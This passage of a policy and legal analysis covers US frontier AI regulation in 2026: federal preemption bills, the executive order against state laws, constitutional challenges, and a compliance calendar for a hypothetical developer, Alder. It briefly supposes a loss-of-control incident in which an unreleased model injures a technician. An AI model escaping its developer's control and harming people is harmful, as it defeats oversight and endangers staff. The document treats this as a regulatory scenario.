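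Bullock's main precedent was *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly override Texas's 2025 AI act, which among other things bans developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material.

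Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (quoted by the news syndicator ArcaMax).

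### The original FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its preemption clause covers only disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, rather than every state law that specifically regulates model development. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce generally applicable laws. The last exception would probably protect California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI.

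The clause names no state law, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it as aimed at statutes like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. In return, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose federal versions of most of their duties:

| | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | Original FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any with a model above 10^26 operations | Same, if revenue exceeds $50 million | Any with a model above 10^26 operations |
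| Heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Ordinary incident reports | 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 15 days in California | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Illinois only, every year | Licensed verifier, every six months | Every year; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier |
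| Start | January 2026 to January 2028 | First audit within a year of enactment | Most duties within 180 days to a year of enactment |
| Effect on state laws | None | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | Ceiling on three subjects, with no end date |

The spending test would change which companies count as large. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years would have the heavier duties under the bill but not under state law. A retail group with a small frontier laboratory could have them under state law but not under the bill.

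In some respects the bill is stricter than any of the state laws. It counts theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even when nobody is hurt. Alder did not have to report its stolen weights to any state, but under the bill it would have had to file a federal report within 72 hours. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed verifier would judge whether safety measures made each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Illinois auditor only has to check whether a developer followed the rules and its own framework. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

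The preemption clause bars laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but the bill does not define "new". SB 53 could survive if the word means duties that states create after the bill passes, but most of it would be preempted if the word means duties beyond the federal ones. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading, but a court would start with the bill's text.

The clause also has no start date, so it would apply from enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. During that year, California might be unable to enforce a framework, and no federal official could enforce one either.

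The clause could also override state rules that the bill does not replace. Its passage on incident reporting applies to state rules for any "AI model", but the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. If New York extended its reporting rule to models above 10^25 operations, the bill could block the change and leave incidents with those models unreported. The new Commerce Department official in charge could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. As leading developers train models more efficiently, federal coverage could shrink, and states would have no power to cover the models left out.

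Some state duties would probably remain. The clause covers disclosure and reporting "by a developer", so it should not affect SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers. The federal bill has no whistleblower section, so it would not replace those protections if they were lost. New York's ownership statement is harder to judge because the clause mentions "registration", but only in a passage about outside checks on catastrophic risk.

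### The proposals of autumn 2026

Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. The draft has no legal effect, but legislators can borrow its wording, so its preemption clause needs the same analysis as a bill's.

Three later proposals treat state law differently. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, changing it from a ceiling on state rules to a floor and adding a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a more powerful successor on its own. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican) published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week.

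Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, a power that no agency has under the three existing state laws.

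| | What it would add to Alder's state duties | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations, without binding safety standards | They stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before Alder releases an advanced model | They stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures start after 18 months | They stay in force |

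The SAFE AI draft comes closest to the Illinois audit, but it would place government evaluators inside the company. In Illinois, Alder chooses and pays its auditor, who visits for a particular engagement. Under MONITOR, the government would examine a model before release, which the Illinois audit does not require.

A federal floor lets each state keep its own coverage threshold. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a federal threshold of 10^26 would not prevent it from applying SB 53 to the additional models. Alder would still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, even if there were a federal deadline, unless New York recognised the federal rule. The SAFE AI draft's main measures would start late, so Alder would have to keep meeting its existing state duties until then.

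Conflict preemption would still be possible. Suppose the MONITOR Act became law, the Commerce Department approved Alder's model, and California then used the emergency shutdown power proposed in its November recommendations. Alder could obey both governments by withdrawing the model, so compliance would not be impossible. It could still argue, as in *Geier*, that California was obstructing a federal decision. A clause preserving stronger state laws would weaken that argument without ruling it out.

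### New York's 72-hour report under each design

The laboratory accident described earlier shows the practical difference. On Tuesday, June 1, 2027, at 15:00, Alder forms a reasonable belief that it lost control of an unreleased model that injured a technician. Suppose that Congress had enacted one of the following designs on March 1 and that any federal reporting system was already running:

| Federal law | New York's rule | What Alder files under the two |
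|---|---|---|
| Floor with a 15-day deadline | Stays in force | New York report by Friday, June 4, and federal report by June 16 |
| Ceiling with a 72-hour deadline | New York cannot enforce it | Federal report by June 4 |
| Three-year freeze with a 15-day federal deadline | Suspended until March 1, 2030 | Federal report by June 16 |
| Ten-year moratorium without a federal rule | Suspended until March 1, 2037 | Nothing |

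The floor creates the most work for Alder. It also leaves New York the most freedom, because the state could shorten its deadline or require reports of hacks that injure no one.

With the ceiling, Alder would file one fewer report and the warning would not be delayed, but New York's Department of Financial Services would no longer receive a report directly. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could opt in to receive federal reports and could sue a developer that failed to file one. If the US Attorney General also sued, the state's case would have to wait. New York could therefore no longer change the rule, though it would keep some power to enforce it.

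The assumption of a working federal system matters because the original FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to create one, in this case until August 28. In June, Alder might have had no federal portal to use and no enforceable duty to report to New York. The bill's separate duty to warn law enforcement of imminent danger does not depend on a portal, so Alder would still have had to give that warning within 24 hours of discovering that a second robotic arm threatened its staff.

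The freeze might not have covered released models, because the Great American AI Act draft defined "development" as what a developer does before deployment. Alder's laboratory model had never left the company, so the freeze would probably have covered it. If a model already on sale had caused the injury, New York could have argued that its reporting rule concerned post-deployment activities and still applied. A cautious developer would have kept reporting to New York until a court decided.

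When a freeze ends, the state law can apply again unless the state has repealed it or Congress has extended the freeze. Alder would need to preserve its New York procedure for three years and retrain staff before March 2030. It should not face penalties for reports it skipped during the freeze, because the draft barred states from both enforcing the laws it covered and "continuing in effect" those laws.

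### One national rule or many

Supporters of a ceiling want developers to have one set of rules. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the original FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. Each additional state can add another agency, form and deadline, and a small frontier developer has fewer lawyers to handle them.

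That cost is smaller than the phrase suggests, because only three states have frontier laws, and New York and Illinois copied most of California's. Bullock wrote in 2025 that most state AI bills never become law and that few of those that pass burden developers much. A US ceiling would also leave Alder's EU duties in place. But the cost could grow if New York makes its own detailed rules and California adopts its November recommendations.

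The argument from expertise is better: Bullock supports strong federal rules because the federal government has far more capacity for technical regulation than any state. Under Illinois's audit requirement, for example, developers will choose and pay their auditors, and the act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for auditors. He expects auditors to compete for business by giving developers as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements and revoke the licences of lenient ones.

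Federal officials may also intervene even if Congress passes no suitable law. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objected that the government had improvised, using powers meant for other purposes and giving Anthropic no due process. Under the original FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, and the developer would be entitled to a hearing.

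The case for the states rests partly on the history of US electricity regulation. Cities regulated electricity first, and states took over much of the work from 1907. Congress gave a federal agency power over interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. Bullock argues that nobody could have sensibly drawn this boundary between state and federal authority a few years after the technology appeared. He recommends preempting only narrow, well-understood kinds of state law, in proportion to the federal rules that replace them, and suggests that even three years may be too long for AI.

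The original FRONTIER Act follows half of that advice. Its list of subjects roughly matches its federal duties, but its ceiling on state law has no end date, while the one in the broader June draft would have expired.

The federal bills also show that state laws can be useful drafts for federal law. The original FRONTIER Act repeats much of Illinois's audit section almost word for word, although Pritzker had signed that law only two and a half weeks earlier. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so a federal ceiling that stopped them would prevent Congress from learning whether they work.

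States also act when Congress does not. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bullock's main objection to broad preemption is based on this inaction. If Congress overrides the states now and then fails to update its own law, the country could be stuck with rules written for the models of 2026. The June draft would have blocked stronger state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks might be much greater. He therefore judged the draft harmful on balance, though he considered its federal duties the best anyone had introduced.

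### Is SB 53 strong enough to be the national rule?

Congress could create a single rule simply by copying SB 53 and overriding everything else. The main objection is that a developer can comply with SB 53 while revealing very little. Bullock cites xAI, whose framework describes its risk management briefly and in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match its competitors' level of detail. SB 53 also failed to cover the Hugging Face hack and requires no outside audit.

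One reply is that SB 53's weakness helped it pass, since Newsom had vetoed the stronger SB 1047. Bullock himself approves of SB 53's light touch and treats the state laws as a foundation for later ones. Another reply is that Congress can copy the law's text and let regulators strengthen it. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks, and the original FRONTIER Act would require minimum standards for them within 180 days.

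That second reply depends on who runs the department. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A reluctant secretary could set low standards, and if those standards were a ceiling, no state could set higher ones. SB 53 would therefore be a reasonable federal floor but a poor ceiling. A floor would extend basic duties to the whole country while still letting New York demand more detail and Illinois require its audits.

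### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then, including H.R. 9925, lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

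Until then, the old Congress can still pass laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would use these last weeks to push through a bill of their choice. The candidates were the original FRONTIER Act and a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating, though the two senators seemed far from a deal. A developer should therefore keep watching Congress in December.

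A broad ceiling or moratorium will be much harder to pass from January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Republicans needed seven Democratic senators when Bullock wrote in 2025, and with 44 seats they will need 16. Democratic leaders will also decide which bills come to a vote. Trahan switched from a ceiling to a floor within weeks of the election, which suggests that she no longer saw a need to offer Republicans preemption in return for their support.

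The election doesn't guarantee a federal floor either. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, whose administration has opposed state regulation, can veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Republicans could also ask for some preemption in exchange for their votes, perhaps a short freeze on state regulation of a few subjects.

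## Weighing executive action and court challenges against state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws with an executive order, which is a president's instruction to federal agencies. An executive order can't override a state statute as an act of Congress can, because a president can't make domestic law without a power granted by Congress or the Constitution.

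The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners. The justices held that his instruction did not bind Texas, because Congress had never made the judgment enforceable in US courts.

State AI laws remain enforceable unless a legislature changes them or a court strikes them down (Schmidt, *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, 2026). But a president can tell federal lawyers to sue, tell agencies to use powers they already have, and attach conditions to federal money where Congress allows it. Trump's order (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) uses all three methods.

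### What the agencies did

| Assignment | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | In place since January 9 |
| Commerce Department: a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | No published list known |
| Commerce Department: a notice denying some broadband money to listed states | March 11, 2026 | No such notice known |
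| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): a statement on when consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposal in July; no final version known |

No agency is publicly known to have used the order against SB 53, RAISE or SB 315.

The litigation task force has been the most active part of the scheme. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* describes Commerce identifying laws and then referring them to the task force. But the order also lets the task force challenge other laws, and the task force acted without a list from Commerce.

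On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to challenge Colorado's AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, such as hiring software. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that.

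Jung counts this as the task force's first win, but it's a weak precedent. The state had agreed to stop enforcing the law before the court acted, so the order is little guide to how a judge would treat a law a state was determined to defend. Colorado had repealed the original act by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The dispute was also about discrimination, which the frontier laws do not regulate.

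In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case. Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) reports that a separate group in the department, formed in November, coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

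Commerce's unfinished list matters more for Alder. Under the order, the department must identify laws that may unconstitutionally "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information". SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 mostly require disclosure and reporting. In February, Republican members of Congress Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy asked Commerce to include RAISE on the list, according to S&P Global (2026). Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the department had missed its deadline, and Jung found no list in late June.

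The FCC's assignment would come closest to replacing the state laws, because it concerns a "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state rules. Even if the commission starts work on the standard, it will need legal authority to adopt it. Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, and an agency cannot displace state law on a subject Congress has not assigned to it. The commission would have difficulty explaining how a safety framework for a model that never leaves Alder's laboratory counts as communications.

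The FTC bases its theory on its power to punish deceptive business practices. In the proposed statement, the commission argues that a company deceives customers if it secretly steers a model's answers towards ideological aims. The FTC (2026) says a state law requiring this would conflict with federal law, and gives Colorado's act as an example. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone.

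This theory fits the frontier laws poorly in any case. None of them requires Alder to change a truthful answer, and all three prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) concludes that state transparency and risk management laws can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users. The firm also expects the FTC to argue that some state laws, such as Colorado's, obstruct federal policy by pressuring developers to alter outputs. That argument would be hard to extend to a law that requires a developer to publish its own safety plan.

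### Broadband money as leverage

The funding condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, through which Congress provided more than $42 billion for internet access. About $21 billion is left. The order would make states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money, which can pay for uses other than building networks, such as workforce training and telehealth.

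The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, postponed its guidance on non-deployment funding in March (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September it let states spend some of the remaining BEAD money on homes and businesses that the first round had missed. Non-deployment spending still needed separate guidance (StateScoop, *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*). At the end of that month, a bipartisan group of senators was pressing the agency for that guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

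The delay means California has not formally lost non-deployment money because of SB 53. States without any AI law have also been waiting.

A dispute over another part of the same programme suggests how an AI condition might work. The administration attached terms to California's broadband construction grant that would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years (Dayen, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, 2026). California accepted the $1.4 billion but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat traffic equally. Consumer advocates had urged the state to refuse (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026).

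A state that challenged an AI condition would have a reasonable case. Under Supreme Court precedent, Congress must state the conditions on its grants clearly, and they must relate to the purpose of the spending. A court would ask where the broadband statute allows Commerce to withhold money because of a law on catastrophic AI risk. The order limits the condition to what federal law allows.

The order also directs agencies to consider similar terms for their other discretionary grants. A state could keep its AI law but would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

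### Pressure on bills that have not passed

Federal pressure has worked better on legislators than on existing laws. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Senator Ken Yager, the Republican sponsor of a Tennessee bill covering both frontier models and companion chatbots, praised the bill at a hearing on March 24, 2026. Two weeks later, after the White House had intervened, he supported an amendment that removed all the frontier rules.

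In Missouri, opponents of a broad bill on AI liability warned that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband funding. The warning had an effect even though Commerce had not published the list or the funding rules that would put the money at risk. Voting for a bill that might cost the state that much is risky for a legislator, even if the state would probably win in court. Frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed after federal pressure.

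Child safety rules for chatbots fared better, which MultiState attributes partly to an exemption in the order. That exemption applies only to the legislation that Trump's advisers were to propose to Congress and does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

Republicans dominate the legislatures of all five states. New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws months after the order. The pressure seems to have kept frontier laws from spreading to Republican states without weakening those in Democratic ones. It also leaves fewer Republican legislators with a state law to defend against preemption by Congress.

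### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Developers hold this right, so a developer or an industry group would normally have to bring a First Amendment claim. The Justice Department could support the claim, as it supported xAI in Minnesota.

Whether a state disclosure law survives a court challenge depends largely on which test the court applies. If a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products, courts usually apply *Zauderer* (1985), which requires the rule to be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. If a state makes a company give its opinion on a contested subject, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must then prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.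 Courts apply an intermediate test to other rules on commercial speech.

The closest AI case concerns California's training data law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they used. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

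The ruling helps California defend the factual parts of a transparency report, such as a model's release date and languages. xAI's trade secret argument would also be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. But a list of datasets is different from an assessment of catastrophic risk, and an early ruling by one district judge does not bind other judges.

Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are more worrying for the state. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce that risk. The court applied strict scrutiny and found both requirements probably unconstitutional.

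Like SB 53, the law in *NetChoice* makes a company assess a risk and explain its response. California's best answer is that the harms are different. The earlier laws pressed companies to judge lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The reports SB 53 requires are therefore more like a car manufacturer's report on its brakes than a newspaper's report on its editorial policy.

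California could also argue that developers choose their own thresholds and methods, but this argument is weaker than it seems, because the social media companies could also choose their own definitions. Alder's opinion on how likely its model is to help a terrorist is contestable too. The safety framework and the published risk summaries are therefore the SB 53 requirements most vulnerable to challenge. Confidential incident reports are easier to defend, because businesses have long reported accidents to regulators.

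New York's demand for detail gives a challenger slightly more to attack. Illinois raises a separate issue because Alder must publish an auditor's criticisms of the company's conduct. In 2014 and 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that regulators could not make companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a phrase about minerals that finance war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Illinois could reply that its audit report carries the auditor's name and mainly records whether Alder kept its promises. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

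### Burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade. The order's objection to state laws that regulate "beyond State borders" relies on this idea.

Courts almost always strike down a state law that favours local companies. If a law treats local and out-of-state companies alike, courts apply *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and uphold it unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The frontier laws apply to local and out-of-state developers on the same terms. Several of the largest developers are based in California, so SB 53 can hardly be meant to protect Californian firms from outside competitors.

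The most useful precedent for the states is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. Almost all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere, so farmers across the country faced the cost of rebuilding their barns. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the ban and held that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state.

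Writing a framework costs a large frontier developer far less, relative to its size, than new barns cost a farmer. A challenger would have to stress the combined cost of complying with different state rules, but the three laws are very similar, which weakens that argument. The argument would be stronger against SB 315's annual audit, or if New York's Department of Financial Services wrote rules that contradicted California's. This looks like the weakest of the three attacks.

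### Conflict with federal law or policy

A challenger who relies on conflict preemption has to identify a federal law that the state law contradicts or obstructs. Congress has not passed such a law on frontier AI, and a general presidential policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation does not substitute for one.

California has won a similar dispute over net neutrality. The FCC abandoned its national rules in 2018 because it considered them harmful, and internet companies argued that California could not then adopt its own. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the commission had given up the legal authority it needed to regulate in this way and so could not stop a state from doing so. A president who prefers light regulation of AI but has no statute to rely on is in a weaker position than the FCC was.

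The best precedent for a challenger is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a California disclosure law. The state had ordered insurers to publish details of policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. President Clinton had negotiated agreements with foreign governments to settle claims on these policies through a voluntary process. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that California's law interfered with those agreements.

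The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 similarly obstructs the president's efforts to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. But *Garamendi* rested on formal agreements with other countries and on the president's traditional power to settle international claims, while the White House accord is an agreement with companies. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which removes one likely source of conflict.

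Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom and supports a national standard, doubts that lawsuits will be enough. Each suit challenges a single law, and the Justice Department has a harder time when no private company sues first. xAI is the most likely plaintiff, given its litigation record in Colorado, California and Minnesota. By contrast, Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. A developer could also wait until a state sought a penalty and then argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional.

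### While a challenge is pending

A state law stays in force during a lawsuit unless the court grants a preliminary injunction. To get one, the challenger has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour a pause. xAI did not get an injunction against the training-data law, so it still had to publish the required information while it litigated.

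A company that successfully challenges a state law may win relief only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. The case concerned a federal policy, but the Court's reasoning about judicial power also applies to injunctions against state officials. Alder should read the exact terms of any order, or of any state's promise not to enforce, before relying on a competitor's victory.

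A court may also block one part of a law and leave the rest. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit kept the injunction against the risk assessments and the provisions tied to them, but lifted it for the rest of the act and sent the case back to the lower court.

Suppose that in June 2027 a federal judge stops California's attorney general from enforcing the safety framework requirement against xAI. Alder was not a party to the case, so it must still publish and follow its own framework. xAI must still report critical safety incidents to California. New York also still requires a framework from both companies, because the order binds only California's officials.

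xAI would be unwise to delete its California framework. An appeals court could restore the requirement at short notice, and it is unsettled whether a state can then seek penalties for the months in between. If California instead agreed to suspend enforcement in return for a federal grant, the attorney general would stop seeking penalties for the length of the agreement. An employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could still sue, because the statute would remain in force.

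## Making a compliance plan while the rules are unsettled

Alder cannot wait for Congress and the courts to decide which rules will last, because two more state laws take effect in January 2027. To avoid spending heavily on work that a federal statute might soon make useless, it should list the duties that already have dates, work out what would happen to each under different federal outcomes, give each an owner, and decide in advance which events would require revising the plan.

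### The calendar to the end of 2028

These are the dates for Alder, a large frontier developer that sells in all three states and the EU. They apply if Alder published its California framework on January 1, 2026, and sends its summaries of internal use on the default schedule.

| Date | What Alder does | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| By December 31, 2026 | Completes the first yearly review of its framework | SB 53 |
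| By December 31, 2026 | If it signed the accord, forms its internal team, hires an auditor and announces a roadmap | White House accord (voluntary) |
| By January 1, 2027 | Registers with New York | RAISE Act |
| January 1, 2027 | Has its framework and 72-hour reporting ready for New York | RAISE Act |
| January 1, 2027 | Has a disclosure statement on file in Illinois; starts 72-hour reporting, machine-readable summaries and whistleblower procedures there | SB 315 |
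| By January 31, 2027 | If it signed the accord, sets minimum standards and tries to convene its board committee | White House accord (voluntary) |
| By April 1, 2027, then every three months | Sends summaries of risk from internal use to all three states | All three state laws |
| By August 2, 2027 | Brings models that it sold in the EU before August 2, 2025, into compliance | EU AI Act |
| By January 1, 2028 | Publishes its framework for Illinois, renews its Illinois statement and completes another yearly review | All three state laws |
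| During 2028 | Hires its first Illinois auditor; publishes the results within 30 days of receiving the report | SB 315 |
| December 2028 | Renews its New York registration and its Illinois statement | RAISE Act, SB 315 |

Some duties depend on Alder's own actions, such as releasing a model or updating an EU Model Report. Alder should add those duties to the calendar as soon as it sets a launch date.

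New York's registration is the most urgent new task. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's new office, DIGIT, has opened registration. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more. The registration lasts two years, so one filed in mid-December 2026 expires in mid-December 2028, or sooner if the details change.

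Illinois requires nearly the same information but also requires a renewal every year. Developers need a statement on file the day the law takes effect, which leaves no time to file afterward. If the state has not opened its form by late December, Alder should write to the agency, offer the information and keep a copy of the letter.

Birch, the small frontier developer, can skip most of the state rows but none of the EU's.

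### Four possible futures

If Congress passes no frontier AI statute, states will continue to regulate alone, and their laws will probably grow stricter. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the governor thinks New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That would probably take a new law, because the rulemaking section of the New York State Senate's text mostly covers reporting and publication. The state's AI oversight office could more easily demand extra information after an incident.

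Under a federal floor, Alder would keep its state work and add federal work to it.

A federal ceiling would replace state rules on the subjects it covered, but the federal rules might not be lighter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws, legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care), and let the government block unsafe models.

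A temporary freeze on state rules would not necessarily reduce compliance work. Under the June 2026 draft, Alder would have had more audits during the freeze than Illinois requires. House Democrats rejected that draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

After the midterms, the first two futures look more likely than the others. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to survive but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. President Trump can veto bills until January 20, 2029, which is after this calendar ends, so states may well continue to regulate alone for the whole period.

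The EU's duties continue in all four futures, because Congress cannot change EU law.

### Sorting the work

In the table, the ceiling column is based on the original FRONTIER Act and the freeze column is based on the June draft. The answers could differ under another bill.

| Work | States continue alone | Federal floor | Federal ceiling | Temporary freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of models, computation and revenue | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
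| Capability tests and security for model weights | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| State frameworks and transparency reports | Keep; New York may ask for more | Keep; add federal content | Change to the federal version | Probably change to the federal version |
| Incident reports to the states | Keep; California may widen its definition | Keep; add a federal report | End; report to the federal agency | Pause for unreleased models; report to the federal agency |
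| Summaries of risk from internal use | Keep | Keep | Probably end | Probably pause |
| State disclosure statements and fees | Keep | Keep | Unclear | Unclear |
| Illinois audit | Start in 2028 | Start in 2028 | Change to a federal audit | Change to a more frequent federal audit |
| Whistleblower procedures | Keep | Keep | Probably keep | Probably keep |
| EU documents, evaluations and incident reports | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

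Alder can sort tasks quickly by asking whether it would still need each one if only the EU's rules remained. If so, Alder will need the task whatever happens to the other rules and should set it up properly now. Capability tests pass this check. The check is unreliable for a model that Alder never sells in Europe, because EU law may not cover that model.

Frameworks and incident reports contain material that Alder will need whichever rules are adopted, but the form and the recipient may change. This is another reason for Alder to store the facts separately from the forms.

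State disclosure statements could become unnecessary, so Alder should spend as little on them as the law allows. A lawyer with a spreadsheet can handle two filings. Alder must still file them because the duty applies in 2027, even though it may end in 2028.

### Owners and the evidence file

The law firm Nelson Mullins, in its *Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, suggests forming a working group of lawyers, AI researchers and security staff, then comparing the company's current practice with each statutory requirement. A group is good at finding gaps, but it may miss deadlines if each member assumes that someone else is filing, so every entry in the compliance calendar should have one named owner and a deputy.

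At Alder, the head of training could be responsible for the computation totals, the head of security for the incident log, and a compliance lawyer for the state filings. The product manager could manage a release checklist that stops a launch until the transparency report is ready. New York and Illinois each require three named contacts. Alder should name the same three people in both states and make sure at least one of them can always answer.

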